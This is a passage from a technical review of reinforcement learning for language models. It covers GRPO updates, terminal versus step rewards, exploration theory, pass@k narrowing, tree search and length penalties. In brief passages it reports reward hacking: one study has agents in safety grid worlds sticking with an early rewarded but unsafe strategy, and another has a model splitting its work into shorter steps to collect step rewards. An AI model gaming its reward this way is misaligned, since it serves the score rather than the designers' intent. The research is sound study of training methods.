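| 0.1 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
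| 0.99 | 3.9% | 15% | 47% |

Larger groups help less than they may appear to in the table, because they also require more attempts. At p = 0.001, the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, regardless of group size. The lack of updates at p = 0.99 matters much less, since the policy has little left to learn.

In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, with groups of four, to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. Over the run, 83% of the programs earned nothing and 74% of the groups produced no update. Rewards began to appear only after about 600 training steps. If the success rate had been 17% on every task throughout, all four programs would have succeeded or all four failed in only about 47% of the groups. So the successes must have clustered on certain tasks or late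 in the run, as one would expect. An average success rate therefore understates how many groups produce no update. In an experiment on flawed verifiers, an even higher proportion of updates, 137 of 150, carried no signal.

Hard problems have a weak effect on the policy even after counting their occasional mixed groups. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, works this out for a simplified problem with one correct action. Supervised training on the correct action would give every problem a weight of 1. GRPO's average update points in the same direction with a weight of

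$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

which is about 0.1 at p = 0.01 and about 10 at p = 0.99.

This seems to contradict *What Broke & Why*, which warns that dividing by the standard deviation gives very hard and very easy problems too much weight. But that warning compares the weights with and without the division, while the comparison here is with supervised training. Without the division, the weight would be p, or 0.01 for the hard problem. The division raises that tenfold, compared with twofold at p = 0.5, but the resulting weight of about 0.1 is still small next to that in supervised training.

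Kaddour also trained a small transformer to reverse strings made from two symbols, with a reward only when the whole output was right. With eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO got 14.5% of strings wrong at length 7 and 50.4% at length 10. Successes are rarer for longer strings, since a random output is correct once in 128 tries at length 7 and once in 1,024 at length 10. But a different update rule, which moves the policy towards a target distribution computed from the group's scores, got only 6.9% and 7.4% wrong with the same kind of reward, so many of GRPO's errors at length 10 came from how it used the few successes it had.

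### How many attempts learning takes

Theorists have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how fast the cost of learning grows with the length of a solution.

Liu and colleagues prove an exponential gap between terminal rewards and rewards for correct steps. In their model, a solution consists of H steps with two choices at each, and only one of the 2<sup>H</sup> paths leads to the right answer. The policy starts out choosing at random and updates after each rollout. With a terminal reward, nothing changes until the policy happens to take the whole correct path. After N such successes, each correct choice has probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−ηN</sup>), where η is the learning rate, so the chance of another success is

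$$\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta N}}\right)^{H}.$$

For N = 0 this is 2<sup>−H</sup>. With 20 steps, the first success takes about a million rollouts on average.

Suppose a judge finds the first wrong step without error, and the trainer rewards every step before it. Half of the initial rollouts make the correct first choice, so the policy soon learns it. About half the rollouts then also get the second choice right, and learning moves down the tree one level at a time. The number of rollouts needed grows only slightly faster than H. This assumes the judge knows a great deal, though, because on a tree with a single correct path, anyone who can spot the first wrong step can find the answer with at most one correction per level.

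Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcomes are nearly as good as step rewards, with a cost that is higher only by a polynomial factor in H. Their learner has a fixed dataset of n past rollouts, each labelled with its total reward. It searches a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions for one whose step rewards add up to the recorded totals, then trains on those estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting error in a policy's estimated value is at most of order

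$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the policy that collected the data does.

The result depends on good coverage and on the total being a sum of step rewards. A combination lock with 20 switches, each up or down, shows why both matter. In a dataset of random settings, each switch is in the correct position half the time, so C is only 2. If each label gives the number of correct switches, settings with switch 7 in the correct position score one point higher on average than the others, and the learner can find the whole combination from a modest dataset. If each label records only whether the lock opened, almost every label is 0 and the learner needs about a million settings.

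Ren and Xie (2026) prove in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that this difference is general. When the outcome is a sum, learning a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of H<sup>4</sup>/ε² rollouts, a factor of H more than the known lower bound for step rewards. When every step must succeed, any learner may need on the order of 2<sup>H</sup> rollouts, even if C is at most 2.

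Checking a final answer is more like testing whether a lock opens than adding up scores for each step, though some mistakes in reasoning don't affect the result. The terminal reward can still be written as a sum in which every step except the last gets zero. But the value of the last step then depends on everything before it, so the state must include the whole text, and good coverage requires whole correct solutions in the data. On the tree of Liu and colleagues, random data gives C = 2<sup>H</sup>, so the polynomial guarantee becomes exponential in H too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models generating one token at a time, covering the steps amounts to covering entire rollouts. The theorems are therefore compatible, and the pessimistic one describes this kind of training better.

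The difficulty remains even when the policy gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that is efficient when a single data distribution can cover the situations that all the candidate policies reach. It also constructs a two-step problem where the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters under outcome rewards, but only polynomially under step rewards. The difficulty also extends beyond policy-gradient methods. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that any algorithm restricted to sampling from a starting model and checking complete answers may need a number of checks proportional to how poorly that model covers the target solutions.

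In practice, pretraining is the main reason a model produces any correct solutions to learn from. A model that gets each of 20 steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight attempts.

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyzes how many reward checks a simplified language model needs when only its last layer learns. If the model produces the correct answer with probability α before reinforcement learning, the number of checks needed to raise that probability to 1 − ε grows roughly as 1/α + 1/ε. If the model starts out hardly better than random, the number can be exponential in the length of the answer. Checking each token as the model writes it makes the growth linear in length.

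These results favour rewarding steps if the judge is reliable and its reward is hard to game. When Liu and colleagues rewarded the whole correct opening of a failed rollout, the model began splitting its work into more and shorter steps. They largely stopped this by leaving the end of the opening unrewarded. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) used step labels differently, and found that a judge trained on them chose better answers from 500 samples than one trained on outcomes.

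### What happens after the first successes

Once some rollouts succeed, the update makes those solutions more likely, and the ones the policy already samples most often gain the most. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra in 20% of rollouts and by geometry in 2%. Training reinforces algebra ten times as often, so its lead over geometry tends to grow. The terminal reward doesn't counteract this, because a policy that always succeeds by algebra already earns the maximum.

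Whether the loss of variety matters depends on how many tries the model gets. Researchers measure success over multiple tries with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a single problem, this is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, where p is the probability that one attempt is correct. In the following invented example, training nearly doubles the average accuracy on two problems but makes one of them very hard to solve even with many tries.

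| | p on problem 1 | p on problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.0005 | 0.475 | 0.56 |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with verified rewards. The trained models did better when each model had one or a few tries per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and often narrows the range of problems it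 can solve.

A model given hundreds of tries at a numerical answer could reach it by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the GSM8K problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the base model's recovery, at least on these easy problems. The base models also did better on programming tasks, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

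Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute the conclusion. Raising p a little changes pass@k at the rate

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For k = 256, this is about 198 at p = 0.001, 20 at p = 0.01 and practically zero at p = 1/8. If the policy solves a problem once in eight rollouts, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 1. Further updates on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but they continue to concentrate the policy on the solutions it already produces most often.

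Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Over the whole run, the share of training weight on problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%.

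Although the average fell, some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, while a larger number of problems it had solved became unsolvable. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems with no successful rollout, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would produce no update from groups of rollouts that all failed, but here a failure scored −1, so training could still push the policy away from the wrong answers it had sampled.

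The argument goes a little too far in treating any problem with one observed success as solved. A problem that the model solves with probability 0.005 per attempt yields at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so an update on it could still help. But the experiment supports the main point that an average can hide gains on individual problems.

Later work is similarly divided. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes which outputs a model produces but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tests a way to preserve the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and attributes most of the method's benefit to preventing the loss of that ability. That study covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

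*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. It reports that training leaves a model's learned features largely unchanged and improves easy problems most. Learning hard problems can extend what the model solves while causing it to forget some easy ones. Pass@k can rise in subjects where the model forgets little, but forgetting hides the gains in subjects where it has trained too long.

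Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.001 per attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so solving it after training doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved it before. Yet raising p from 0.001 to 0.3 makes a large practical difference to anyone who can make only a few attempts. The evidence for narrowing is good for the open models and training runs tested, but it doesn't show that terminal rewards can never expand the set of problems a model can solve.

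### Choosing which problems to train on

Dynamic sampling avoids wasted updates by discarding unanimous groups and drawing new problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. This keeps the size of the update steady, but the model still generates the discarded rollouts. With groups of 16, each mixed group requires about 108 rollouts at p = 0.01 and about 1,000 at p = 0.001.

Other methods focus on problems of medium difficulty from the start. Nomand and colleagues derive a rule that divides rollouts among problems in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This minimises the noise in the update if the variance of that noise is proportional to p(1 − p). A problem at p = 0.01 gets a fifth as many rollouts as one at p = 0.5, and one at p = 0.001 gets about a sixteenth as many.

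That is sensible for learning quickly from a fixed number of rollouts, but it steers training away from the problems that matter most for pass@256. Chen, Zheng and colleagues do nearly the reverse, estimating how much each problem could still add to pass@k and concentrating updates on the problems that could add the most. Their method improved average pass@k over a wide range of k on several reasoning benchmarks.

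A curriculum starts with easier problems so that the model can later learn from hard ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that when no rollout is correct, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce. If practice on related problems raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.05, the chance that a group of 16 rollouts produces an update rises from 1.6% to 56%. This works only if the skills carry over to the harder problems. The forgetting reported in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* suggests that a curriculum should keep including easy problems after it moves on to hard ones.

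## How each reward directs the search for a first correct answer

With a terminal reward, a problem contributes nothing to training until some rollout solves it. A step penalty scores every rollout, including failures, so it might help a policy reach its first success sooner. In one well-studied kind of problem, the first success comes far sooner with a step penalty.

### Why charging for actions can speed up search

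Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that have to find a goal in a world where every action has a fixed effect. One of their methods was Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward for taking action a in state s. In its simplest form, the learner updates the entry after each action to

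$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where r is the reward it just received and s′ is the state it reached. It then takes the action with the highest entry and breaks ties at random. All entries start at zero.

Suppose the learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Until it reaches the goal, every update leaves its value estimates at zero, so it chooses actions at random. If the goal is 20 moves away, and at each point one action leads forward and the other leads back to the start, the learner has to choose the forward action 20 times in a row. That takes about 2.1 million actions on average, and each extra move roughly doubles the number.

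Suppose instead that every action costs 1 and reaching the goal only ends the costs. Once the learner tries an action, that action's entry drops to −1 or lower, while the entries for untried actions stay at 0, so the learner prefers actions it hasn't tried. After it has tried every action in a state, the entries for actions leading to that state fall too, and the learner moves away from areas it has already searched.

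*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the result. With zero initial values, the time to learn good behaviour under the goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states, but under the action penalty, on the order of |A||S|² steps are enough, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. In the example, |A||S|² = 2 × 21² = 882.

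The step penalty works because of the initial values in the table of estimates. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Koenig and Simmons, 1996) proved that changing these values also makes the problem tractable. The usual change is optimistic initialisation, which means starting the estimates higher than the true values are likely to be (Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling, 2014, *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*). A table of zeros is already optimistic when every action is penalised, because no true value is above zero, but it is pessimistic when only reaching the goal is rewarded.

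Pessimistic initial value estimates can keep a learner from finding the better option. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with two actions, with rewards of 0.1 and 1. A greedy learner that starts with both estimates at zero picks its first action at random. If it picks the worse action, that action's estimate rises above zero and the learner never tries the other.

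Sowerby and colleagues tested the action penalty on a chain of 60 states with the start at one end and the goal at the other, using a discount factor of γ = 0.95. They also computed each reward's action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes the right action easier to identify from noisy estimates.

| Reward | Each step | At the goal | Action gap |
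|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 0 | 1 | 0.0024 |
| Action penalty | −1 | 0 | 0.0485 |
| Both | −1 | 1 | 0.0509 |

Q-learning did better with either version of the penalty than with the goal reward alone, partly because the penalty widens the gaps between action values. On this chain, the value of any action under the penalty is 20 times its value under the goal reward, minus 20, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. A goal reward of 20 would produce the same gaps, but a learner starting from zeros would still wander until it reached the goal by chance. The subtraction helps the learner find the goal the first time because it puts every true value below the initial zeros in the table.

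The chain is also an easy test because a wrong move undoes only one step of progress. A random walk reaches the far end after about 3,500 moves, far fewer than in the exponential worst case.

Something similar happens when a neural network replaces the table. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, trained a network to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which requires building up momentum. When the only reward was for reaching the goal, occasionally sending the car back to its starting point sped up learning, mainly because the car found the goal more often. When every step gave a reward of −1, the resets made little difference, and finding the goal was no longer the main obstacle. But this network still estimated the value of each action and usually chose the action with the highest estimate.

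### Why language models may not get the same benefit

GRPO only compares a rollout with the others in its group, and has no estimate for an action the policy hasn't tried. If every rollout fails after the same number of steps, a step penalty lowers all the rewards equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. If they all fail but their lengths differ, the shortest has the highest reward, so the update makes it more likely. The penalty would then push the policy towards failing sooner, rather than towards untried actions as it does in Q-learning.

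This argument is based on the form of the update, and an experiment could still show that other effects outweigh it. A constant penalty, like a baseline, leaves the average update unchanged. In REINFORCE without a baseline, the penalty does push the policy away from each action it samples, because every sampled action receives a negative reward, but these pushes cancel on average and add only noise.

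Optimistic values might not help much with text. The Koenig and Simmons bound is polynomial in the number of states, but every partial text is a separate state, so the tree that Liu and colleagues analysed, with 20 steps and two choices at each, has about two million states. Since text never returns to an earlier state, a penalty on such a tree can at best stop the learner from repeating complete solutions that have already failed. Trying solutions without repeats takes about 524,000 attempts on average, half as many as guessing at random. A network that recognised similar texts could do better by abandoning a whole approach after a few failures, but it would have to learn which texts are similar.

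The closest test on a language model penalizes only steps that reveal nothing new. Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding a butter knife, washing it and putting it away. Each step is one command, and an episode can have up to 50 steps. Whenever the game's reply matched an earlier reply in the same episode, the agent lost 1/40 of the reward for success. Every invalid command gets the reply "Nothing happens", so the agent is penalized for each one after the first.

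They trained two agents with PPO, using the same settings and random seed, and turned the penalty off for one of them. After 100 training steps:

| | No penalty | Penalty on repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Success, familiar scenes | 39.1% | 57.8% |
| Success, new scenes | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Repeated replies, familiar scenes | 59.3% | 37.0% |
| Target object found, new scenes | 64.8% | 85.9% |

The penalised agent started repeating itself less before it started succeeding more often in training, which suggests that better exploration caused the gain. By training step 50, it repeated itself in 51.5% of replies, against 66.1% for the other agent, but the two succeeded about equally often in training (20.7% and 21.3%). Dupty and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the later difference could be luck.

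Their penalty also differs from an ordinary step penalty in the way the argument implies it should. It distinguishes new moves from repeated ones, so it doesn't cancel out between two failures of equal length. The designers wrote a preference for untried moves into the reward, whereas a Q-learner gets that preference from its Q-table. They didn't test a penalty on every step. ALFWorld also gives an agent little opportunity to reduce its total penalty by failing early, because failed episodes typically run until the step limit.

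### What a pretrained starting policy changes

The exponential figures assume that the learner starts by choosing at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, examined how hard it is to learn from that start in 155 common test environments, including Atari games and small grid worlds. They built a complete table of states for each environment, sometimes with more than 100 million states, so they could check whether the action that looks best when a player acts at random afterwards is also the best action for an expert.

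"Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon" tested PPO in 155 environments. In 104 of them, the action with the highest expected return, assuming random actions afterward, was always optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

They turned this observation into a general measure. Imagine a planner that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each sequence m times with some exploration policy, and averages the rewards. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the process from the next state. With A actions to choose from, each decision requires A<sup>k</sup>m rollouts, which is the same as A<sup>H</sup> if

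$$H = k + \log_A m.$$

The effective horizon is the smallest H with which the planner reliably finds an optimal policy. Bounds based on it correlated at 0.81 with the number of samples PPO needed. The measure depends on both the reward and the exploration policy, so it can also predict the effect of changing either.

In the 20-step tree, if the planner completes its attempts at random, the right first step leads to a correct answer only once in about 524,000 completions, and H is about 20. If a pretrained model completes them and gets each step right 90% of the time, the right first step leads to a correct answer in 13.5% of completions. About 16 completions per option are then enough to find the whole path more often than not, so H falls to 5 and the planner needs 32 rollouts per decision instead of about a million.

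A step penalty can undo some of this advantage if the policy is allowed to quit. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.01, and the model can also give a wrong answer at the outset without penalty. A full attempt incurs a total penalty of 0.20 and succeeds 12% of the time, so it earns −0.08 on average, which is worse than the 0 from quitting. A policy that had learned the right path would earn 0.80. Under the terminal reward, the planner only has to look one step ahead, because any chance of success is better than none. Under the penalty, it has to look five steps ahead, where the right opening succeeds 20.6% of the time, just enough to outweigh the 0.20 penalty.

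So a penalty that is harmless for a trained policy can be too high for an untrained one. In this example, the break-even penalty is 0.05 per step for the trained policy but only about 0.006 for the starting model.

Pretraining can also make a policy settle on a strategy too soon. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid worlds built for safety research. The models were competent enough at the start to find a strategy that earned some reward, and they stuck with it before discovering safer ones. Prompts to explore, finer credit for individual actions and a bonus for randomness didn't solve the problem. A good starting policy makes it easier to find a first rewarded strategy, which may not be one the designer wanted.

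### When the charge falls on exploration itself

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a more striking failure in small neural networks, none of them language models, trained on a grid game called MysteryPath. The agent has to cross the grid along an invisible path. Stepping off the path sends it back to the start, so it has to find the path by trial and error and remember what it has learned.

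In the basic version, the agent gets 1 for reaching the end and nothing otherwise. In the penalty version, it also loses 1/128 for each step off the path, where 128 is the maximum episode length. The table gives average success rates over ten runs. E3B and NovelD are novelty bonuses, which reward the agent for observations unlike its earlier ones.

| Network | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty + E3B | Penalty + NovelD |
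|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the penalty, all six networks stopped stepping off the path and spent all 128 steps on tiles they had learned were safe. Their choices remained highly random, but only among safe moves, so a designer who monitored randomness alone would have missed the problem.

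Malegaonkar and colleagues point out that the penalty leaves the optimum unchanged because an agent can avoid every fall. But an agent that is still discovering the path will usually fall a few times, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how often it succeeds. At a success rate of 0.20, the highest any network reached with the goal reward alone, an agent that falls more than 25 times per episode loses more than it gains. Early in training, when success is close to zero, even one fall is a net loss. Standing still on a safe tile earns zero, so the networks learned to do that.

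The novelty bonuses restored success in the five networks with memory, although they helped the GRU and LSTM much less than the other three. GatedDeltaNet recovered equally well with NovelD, whose bonus per step was only 0.3 times the penalty for a fall, and with E3B, whose bonus was 2.6 times the penalty, so the bonus didn't have to outweigh the penalty. The network without memory gained nothing, because it couldn't remember a path after finding it.

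In a second game, the agent had to look at an object near the start and later choose the matching branch of a corridor. A comparable penalty on moves caused no collapse there, which Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute to the lack of a safe place where the agent could stay without penalty. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because three of the networks were guessing between the two branches even without the penalty, so their scores could not fall much. The scores of the two that had learned something useful dropped only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.68 and from 0.86 to 0.79, well within the variation between runs.

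MysteryPath and the Koenig and Simmons result penalize different actions, which explains the apparent conflict between them. In Koenig and Simmons's setting, every action receives the same penalty until the agent reaches the goal, so the agent can't reduce its total penalty by avoiding the search. In MysteryPath, only exploratory moves are penalized. A language model with a step penalty falls between these cases because every step receives the same penalty, but the model can stop the penalties at any time by giving an answer, right or wrong.

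Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, show how well a constant step penalty can work without such an exit. They trained robot arms, simulated and real, with a reward of −1 at every time step until the arm reached its target. If time ran out, the arm moved to a new starting position, received an extra penalty for the move and continued the same episode with the same target. In their example, an arm that times out three times at 100 steps, receives a penalty of 20 for each reset and then succeeds in 25 steps has a total reward of −385.

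In simulation, these arms learned more slowly than arms rewarded at each step for being near or inside the target, but their final policies reached the target about three times as fast on an easy version of the task and twice as fast on a hard one.

The constant penalty improved the policy once it had some successes to learn from, but the starting policy first had to reach the target by chance often enough. Vasan and colleagues suggest at least ten times in 20,000 steps, which with their settings means that about one in eight batches of training data contains a success. They could raise the number of chance successes by changing the time limit, though a longer limit gives the arm more time to get stuck as well as more time to reach the target. Four real robots that met this condition learned to work from camera images within two to three hours.

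### Searching an explicit tree

A system can also search for a correct answer without changing the model's weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) defines tree search as a search guided by a value function, in which each node is a partial solution and each branch adds a step. The language model proposes the steps. Unlike GRPO, tree search keeps a separate value for each branch, so the Koenig and Simmons effect can occur again.

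A common rule for choosing the next branch a to explore is to pick the one with the highest

$$Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a}.$$

P(a) is the prior, the probability the language model gives to that step. N is the number of attempts made from this node so far, and n<sub>a</sub> is the number that went through branch a. Q(a) is the average result of those attempts. After each attempt, the search passes the result back up the path and updates the average at every branch. With a terminal reward, the result is 1 or 0. With a step cost, each branch receives the terminal reward minus the cost of its own step and all later steps.

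Until an attempt succeeds, every Q under the terminal reward is zero, so the search chooses steps using only their priors and attempt counts. If one step has a prior of 0.98 and another has 0.02, the search makes about 50 attempts at the first before it tries the second.

Suppose the model proposes three ways to open a solution, and all ten search attempts so far have failed. The first opening leads to a wrong answer after two steps, and the second after eight. The search hasn't tried the third, which starts with a value of zero. The table compares a terminal reward with the same reward minus 0.05 per step.

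| Opening | Prior | Attempts | Q, terminal | Score, terminal | Q, with cost | Score, with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.55 | 6 | 0 | 0.248 | −0.10 | 0.148 |
| Long | 0.40 | 4 | 0 | **0.253** | −0.40 | −0.147 |
| Untried | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.158 | 0 | **0.158** |

With the terminal reward alone, the search returns to the long opening. With the step penalty, it tries the new one, even though the model assigns it a low probability. As in Q-learning, the penalty makes both failed openings look worse than an untried one. But it also penalizes the long opening four times as heavily as the short one, although the table shows only that both have failed. If the correct answer is eight steps deep, the penalty delays finding it.

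The long opening can remain at a disadvantage even after its first success. If the next attempt through it reaches a correct answer and earns 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, its average over five attempts is −0.20, still below the −0.10 of the short opening, which has never led to a correct answer. Under the terminal reward, the averages would be 0.20 for the long opening and 0 for the short one. A search that keeps the best result for each branch instead of the average avoids this problem, and a search with a reliable verifier can stop at the first correct answer.

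Designers can also reverse the preference for untried steps. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, whose published search settings include a value penalty for unvisited branches. This penalty works against optimistic starting values and keeps the search on branches it has already begun to explore.

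How much a step penalty discourages backtracking depends on which steps it counts. If a search abandons a four-step dead end and then finds a four-step solution, a penalty on the final path counts only the four steps of the solution. If a model writes the same work as one chain of thought, the penalty counts all eight. Li's controller receives the same penalty for backtracking and then branching as for seven ordinary steps, but no penalty for giving up. On a branch that looks hopeless, these penalties alone favour giving up, though Li's other rewards may outweigh the difference.

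Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Cost-Augmented Monte Carlo Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Planning*, tested a search with costs on puzzles about stacking blocks. A plan that reaches the goal earns 100 minus its total cost, so the deduction works like a correct-only penalty. With no limit on the budget, the search and the plain GPT-4.1 model on which it was built had these success rates:

| Steps in the shortest plan | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
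|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The search does much better on short plans and much worse on long ones. Zhang and Liu attribute the decline to the search prioritizing low-cost solutions. But their reward applies the deduction only after a plan has reached the goal, so the deduction can't explain why the search fails to get there. Limited search depth or poor proposals from the model seem at least as likely, though the results can't establish the cause without a version of the search that ignores cost.

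Li and Tao (2026), in *LiTS*, found that when the number of possible steps was unlimited, the model kept suggesting similar ones. This lack of variety limited the search more than the quality of the reward did.

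## Why small length penalties can make training collapse

With only a terminal reward, answers can keep getting longer without getting much better. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a paper on training a trillion-parameter model, reports that doubling the response limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but raised the reward only marginally. Many developers therefore add a length penalty. A small one looks safe because, if no rollout can exceed 8,000 tokens, a penalty of 0.000001 per token can lower the optimal policy's accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

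That bound applies only to the optimal policy, though. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* warns that length penalties under GRPO tend to make accuracy collapse abruptly as answers get shorter, often early in training.

### What the main formulas charge for

Let c be 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't, ℓ the number of tokens in the response, and λ the penalty per token. With a linear length penalty, the reward is c − λℓ. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the version that penalises length only when the response is correct, c(1 − λℓ).

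Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, compare each correct answer with the other correct answers to the same problem:

$$R = c\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - m}{s}\right)\right).$$

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Kimi k1.5 model's penalty is also relative to the group. According to *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), it scales each response's length by where it falls between the shortest and longest in the group.

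*DAPO* (2025), the GRPO variant that came up earlier for its length correction, also has a penalty that applies only near the length limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes it as a deduction of

$$\lambda\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\ell - L_0}{L_{\max} - L_0}\right),$$

so nothing happens until an answer passes L<sub>0</sub> tokens.

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a target length n in the prompt and uses the reward c − α|n − ℓ|, which penalises answers for being too short as well as too long. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a maximum and rewards only correct answers, by multiplying c by a factor of α(n − ℓ) + 0.5 that is clipped to between 0 and 1.

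The table applies these formulas to answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. The first two rows use λ = 0.0001, and the third uses α = 0.2, m = 2,000 and s = 1,000. In the fourth, the penalty starts at 2,000 tokens and reaches 1 at 4,000. The last two rows use α = 0.0003 and n = 2,000.

| Penalty | Short correct | Long correct | Short wrong | Long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all rollouts | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
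| Correct-only | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-relative (Arora and Zanette) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Near the limit (DAPO) | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Target length (L1) | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Ceiling (L1-Max) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

Every formula scores these correct answers above the wrong ones. The formulas differ mainly in how they score wrong answers. The linear penalty always scores the shorter wrong answer higher, the near-limit penalty does so only past its threshold, and the target-length penalty gives the higher score to whichever wrong answer is closer to the target length. The other three give all wrong answers the same score.

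### How λ drops out of the update

Suppose a model fails a problem four times, in 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 tokens. With only a terminal reward, all four attempts score the same, so the group produces no update. With a linear penalty of λ per token, the mean reward is −1,300λ and the standard deviation is about 224λ. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the mean by the standard deviation, so λ cancels.

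| Length | Reward | GRPO advantage | Without the division, λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1,000λ | +1.34 | +0.0003 |
| 1,200 | −1,200λ | +0.45 | +0.0001 |
| 1,400 | −1,400λ | −0.45 | −0.0001 |
| 1,600 | −1,600λ | −1.34 | −0.0003 |

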